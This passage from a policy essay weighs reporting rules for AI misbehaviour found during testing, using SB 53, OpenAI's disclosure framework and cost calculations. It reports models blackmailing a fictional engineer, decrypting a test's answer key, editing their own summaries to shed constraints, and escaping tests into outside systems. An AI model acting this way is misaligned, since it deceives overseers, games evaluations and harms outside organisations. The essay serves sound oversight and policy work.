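A second approach covers misbehaviour during a test only if the testers had not set out to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena favour such reports, but would keep them short and use narrow definitions only for more onerous disclosures. SB 53 already excludes provoked deception, but it doesn't require the developer to record beforehand what a test is meant to provoke. Medical researchers make a similar record when they register a clinical trial's main outcome before enrolling patients.

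In the mock accounting office, the testers would state in their plan that they intend to threaten to replace the model to try to make it hide its mistakes. If the model then deleted the log entry, they would have nothing to report. If it also emailed the firm's payment records to an address the testers never mentioned, they would report that, because the plan did not cover it.

A developer might be tempted to rewrite the plan after the test. To prevent this, it could send the authority a digital fingerprint of the plan beforehand. This is a short code calculated from the text, and any edit to the text would change the code. Officials could not read the plan from the code, but they could later use it to check that the plan was the original. They would also have to reject plans so vague that they exempted everything.

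Testers could push as hard as they liked toward the behaviour in their plan without triggering a report. They would still have a reason to read the transcripts less closely, since they would only have to report the surprises they noticed.

Under this rule, an authority would miss the warnings from provoked findings, some of which concern the most dangerous behaviour, so it would need another way to receive them.

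### Send confidential summaries

Periodic summaries could include both provoked and unexpected findings. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risks already work somewhat like this. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for more kinds of information, and would let companies anonymise and combine their reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. They cite evaluators such as METR, who argue that regular deadlines also remove a reason to rush assessments just before a release.

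The earlier calculation shows how this could protect testing. A developer runs a test if ps(B − R) > k, where p is the chance of a serious fault, s is the chance that the test finds it, B is the value of finding it early, R is the cost of reporting it and k is the cost of the test. In the invented example, p is 0.2, B is $40 million, and the harder test raises s from 0.5 to 0.6 for an extra $0.5 million.

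Suppose that a separate report on a serious finding costs the developer $20 million, mostly because an investigation or a delayed release may follow. The harder test is then worth

0.2 × 0.1 × ($40 million − $20 million) = $0.4 million

more than the basic one, so the developer doesn't run it. Summaries change R. If a confidential entry in a summary costs the developer only $5 million, the harder test is worth an extra $0.7 million and the developer runs it. Listing a few more trivial oddities in a summary also costs very little.

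The fall in R depends on how officials behave. If they opened an investigation every time a summary contained something alarming, R would soon return to $20 million.

Summaries also arrive late and can hide a result in an average. For example, an overall rate for the accounting office would conceal how much the threat of replacement mattered. The authority would need separate counts for each condition, a description of how the testers applied pressure, and some sample transcripts, like those in the EU's model reports.

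Summaries of test findings remove most of a developer's reason to relabel contained findings, since the authority receives them either way. But a developer could hide a break-in among the test results, so developers still need to report events with external effects separately and promptly.

### Set minimum testing requirements

A reporting duty discourages testing less when developers can't save themselves trouble by skipping a test. This is Arnold and Llerena's answer to the deterrence argument, and the EU's adversarial testing requirement follows the same logic. California may be moving in this direction. On 18 November 2026, it proposed safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

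In the calculation, a minimum requirement adds a new term, M, the penalty that the developer expects for not testing. It now tests if

ps(B − R) + M > k.

If the fine is $1 million and discovery is certain, the developer keeps the basic test until R reaches $40 million, compared with $30 million without the requirement. The improvement is modest because the fine is small.

The same fine could preserve the harder test if the law covered that test. With R at $20 million, the test is only $0.1 million short of being worthwhile, so slightly more than a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would be enough. But an inspector would have to notice that the testers had left out the email about replacement.

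The law could instead require a developer's testers to find, say, six out of ten faults that researchers have planted in a model. That would avoid prescribing test scenarios, but planting realistic faults takes skill, and testers who find them may still miss faults that weren't planted.

A minimum could also require developers to search their old transcripts for break-ins. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone finds the break-in.

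Minimum testing requirements produce findings but don't ensure that anyone receives them, and they do nothing to prevent relabelling, so they only work alongside a duty to report.

### Protect developers that report promptly

Aviation authorities and the EPA attracted reports by waiving or reducing penalties. The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protections for voluntary sharing. It says such sharing quickly loses value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A law could extend those protections to mandatory reports filed on time.

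This also lowers R, but perhaps not by much. A contained finding usually breaks no rule, so suppose only $1 million of the $20 million comes from possible penalties. Waiving them reduces R to $19 million, which makes the harder test worth an extra $0.42 million, still less than the $0.5 million it costs. If the law also stopped opponents from using the report as evidence in lawsuits, R might fall to $12 million. The harder test would then be worth an extra $0.56 million, and the developer would run it.

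The same protection also gives developers more reason to report what they find. If being caught concealing a finding costs $50 million, a developer with R at $20 million reports the finding only if the chance of being caught is at least 40%. With R at $12 million, that threshold falls to 24%.

Legal protection for reports works best for real intrusions, where the developer may have broken a law and has more to fear from reporting. It should cover the report but not the underlying facts, so a company like Hugging Face could still sue using its own server records. A developer should lose the protection if it files a break-in as a research finding or reports it only after outsiders have made it public.

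### Let an outside auditor classify events

An auditor could check whether events that a developer calls test findings stayed inside the test. Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors are well placed to gather the facts after a breach like the one at Hugging Face. California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed at least one law on AI auditing by 30 September 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. Illinois has also legislated for audits in SB 315.

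Audits of this kind prevent relabelling only if the auditors can examine events that the developer chose not to report. Otherwise, a company could pass an audit of its written safety procedures even if it had filed a break-in as a research result.

Random checks would also miss rare events. In the earlier invented example, a company sorts 20,000 events and mistakenly files 20 real intrusions as research. An auditor who reads 500 of the research files at random has about a 40% chance of finding any of the 20. If network records showed outside connections in 400 of the files, including all 20 intrusions, an auditor who read 50 of those 400 files at random would have about a 94% chance. The right to inspect network records may therefore matter more than the number of files the auditor reads.

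Auditing could encourage developers to keep less thorough records, so the law would have to specify which records they must keep. The auditor might also be less independent if the developer chooses and pays them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider outside checks essential to the law. They describe SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims. They conclude that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. This supports auditing in general, but it does not settle whether auditors or officials should make the final decision on what counts as an incident.

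### How the rules compare

| Rule | Effect on testing | Warnings lost | Risk of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report external effects | Very little deterrence, except for tests with live internet access | All contained findings | Low, because the test's purpose doesn't matter |
| Report unexpected findings | Little deterrence, but testers may read transcripts less closely | Provoked findings | Moderate, and high if plans can be vague |
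| Send confidential summaries | Little deterrence if officials keep them confidential and don't overreact | Few, but they arrive late and averages can hide them | Low for contained findings, high for break-ins |
| Set minimum testing requirements | More testing, mostly of kinds that a law can specify | None, if developers must also report the results | Unchanged |
| Protect prompt reports | Less deterrence, especially if the protection covers lawsuits | None | Lower, because relabelling forfeits the protection |
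| Use an outside auditor | Extra cost and a reason to keep thin records | Depends on what the auditor passes on | Low if the auditor can inspect unreported events |

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised its own standard for disclosing misalignment. It published the standard on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework covers training and testing as well as models in use, so it includes many contained findings that no American law requires OpenAI to report.

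Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to investigate and publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. OpenAI has set no timetable for complex cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case.

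The framework therefore has deadlines for mild cases but none for the most serious. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since a complicated breach takes time to understand. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already finished its analysis. But a developer can send a short notice first and the explanation later. SB 53 already allows this by letting a developer amend its initial report when it learns more.

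The six reports describe some striking behaviour that was contained. One unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints, and ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. OpenAI probably would not have published this if it feared all disclosure. But it chose what to publish, and it says the reports neither cover every known case nor reflect the full range of severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The oldest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

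The new framework deals with part of the relabelling problem, because calling an event misalignment no longer excludes it from the disclosure process, although OpenAI still decides what to publish. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI explained its earlier silence about the wiki by saying it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and communicated it through publications such as system cards.

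OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Until outsiders can apply those criteria, they can't tell whether a missing report means nothing happened.

### The most promising combination

Prompt reports of external effects and regular summaries of contained findings complement each other best. Recording the purpose of tests in advance helps officials interpret the summaries. Minimum testing requirements keep developers producing findings, and protection for prompt reports lowers R further. Auditors check that developers have correctly sorted events between prompt reports and summaries.

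The developer would report case (a), behaviour that testers set out to provoke, in the next quarterly summary, or in an earlier one if it wanted to release the model sooner. For the blackmail of the fictional engineer, Anthropic would give the rate for each version of the scenario and explain that the scenario left the model only two options. The finding would not count as an incident and would not by itself trigger an investigation.

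Developers would usually report case (b), contained misbehaviour that testers were not looking for, in the same summary and mark it as unexpected. Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of the answer key would go there, since models often cheat on tests and one more example is not urgent. A few kinds of surprise, such as a model disabling the developer's monitoring or trying to escape from a test, would need a short confidential notice within 15 days. The altered summaries at OpenAI would probably need one if nobody had set out to provoke them, but OpenAI would send a single notice about the behaviour instead of 27.

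In case (c), where misbehaviour during a test has an external effect, the developer would notify the authority within days of discovering it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have sent a brief notice when Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, even though the models were doing hacking exercises. It would have explained the causes in a later report, and it would have kept its protection from penalties if it had met the deadline.

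The combination still deters some testing. In the calculation, with summaries, the harder test leaves the developer $0.2 million better off than the basic one. Suppose the harder test also adds a 0.5% chance of a break-in, and reporting a break-in costs the developer $20 million. The expected cost is $0.1 million, so the developer still runs the test. At 1%, the expected cost is $0.2 million and the advantage disappears. The developer then has to seal the test better or drop it, and the public would often prefer either to running the test as it is.

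### Work for the agency

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. Cal OES is a disaster-response agency, and interpreting the results of a sabotage test requires quite different skills from coordinating a wildfire response.

The number of reports can be kept small, mostly by letting developers group their findings. As an invented example, suppose six developers each send four summaries and ten short notices a year. If a specialist spends two weeks on each summary and two days on each notice, the work takes 72 weeks, or less than two full-time jobs. If the developers instead each reported 400 findings separately, at two days per report, the agency would need about 20 specialists.

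Even two suitable specialists may be hard to keep. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Cal OES, but others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that receiving reports is different from being able to act on them, and recommends building the capacity to respond at the same time as the reporting duty. Without that capacity, reports can pile up, as in EPA's backlog of more than 3,000 chemical notices.

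The agency would also need to be able to adjust the rules without a new law. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators narrow powers to refine what companies must report as models change. But a developer that doesn't know what next year's definition will cover may allow for a higher R when it plans its tests.

### The risk of leaks

A leak could undo most of the benefit of confidential summaries. If an entry normally costs the developer $5 million and a leak would add another $50 million, a 20% chance of a leak raises R to $15 million, the point at which the developer drops the harder test.

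CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may redact SB 53's incident reports even before sharing them with lawmakers. The law also directs agencies to consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity before passing anything on, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These precautions are useful, but every office that receives a copy adds to the risk of a leak.

Limiting the reports to a few officials would reduce that risk but make the warnings less useful. Arnold and Llerena want states to share more with federal agencies, which have more expertise in national security, and to warn companies about software flaws that models have discovered. As a compromise, the agency could share the flaw and the behaviour widely but keep the developer's name and the test transcripts confidential. Hugging Face, for example, could have checked its own defences without knowing which company's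 agents had escaped.

Leaked transcripts could also harm people outside the company. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help someone misuse a similar model, so the agency would need much better security than it does for ordinary business records.

### Costs for developers

OpenAI says that stronger security for training and testing its models has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. The cost it describes is for safeguards and monitoring, which are far more expensive than filling in a form. But a duty to report external effects is of little use if developers can't detect them, so some of the expense is unavoidable.

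Large companies can handle the work of reporting more easily. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, doubts that OpenAI's competitors all have the same resources, and the new rules could help OpenAI keep its lead. Regulators could require the same brief notice of a break-in from every developer, since the victim suffers the same harm regardless of who built the model. They could then require quarterly summaries and audits only from the largest developers. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction. A smaller developer with a very capable model would then send the authority no routine test results, so the exemption would have to end if its models became as dangerous as those of the leading developers.
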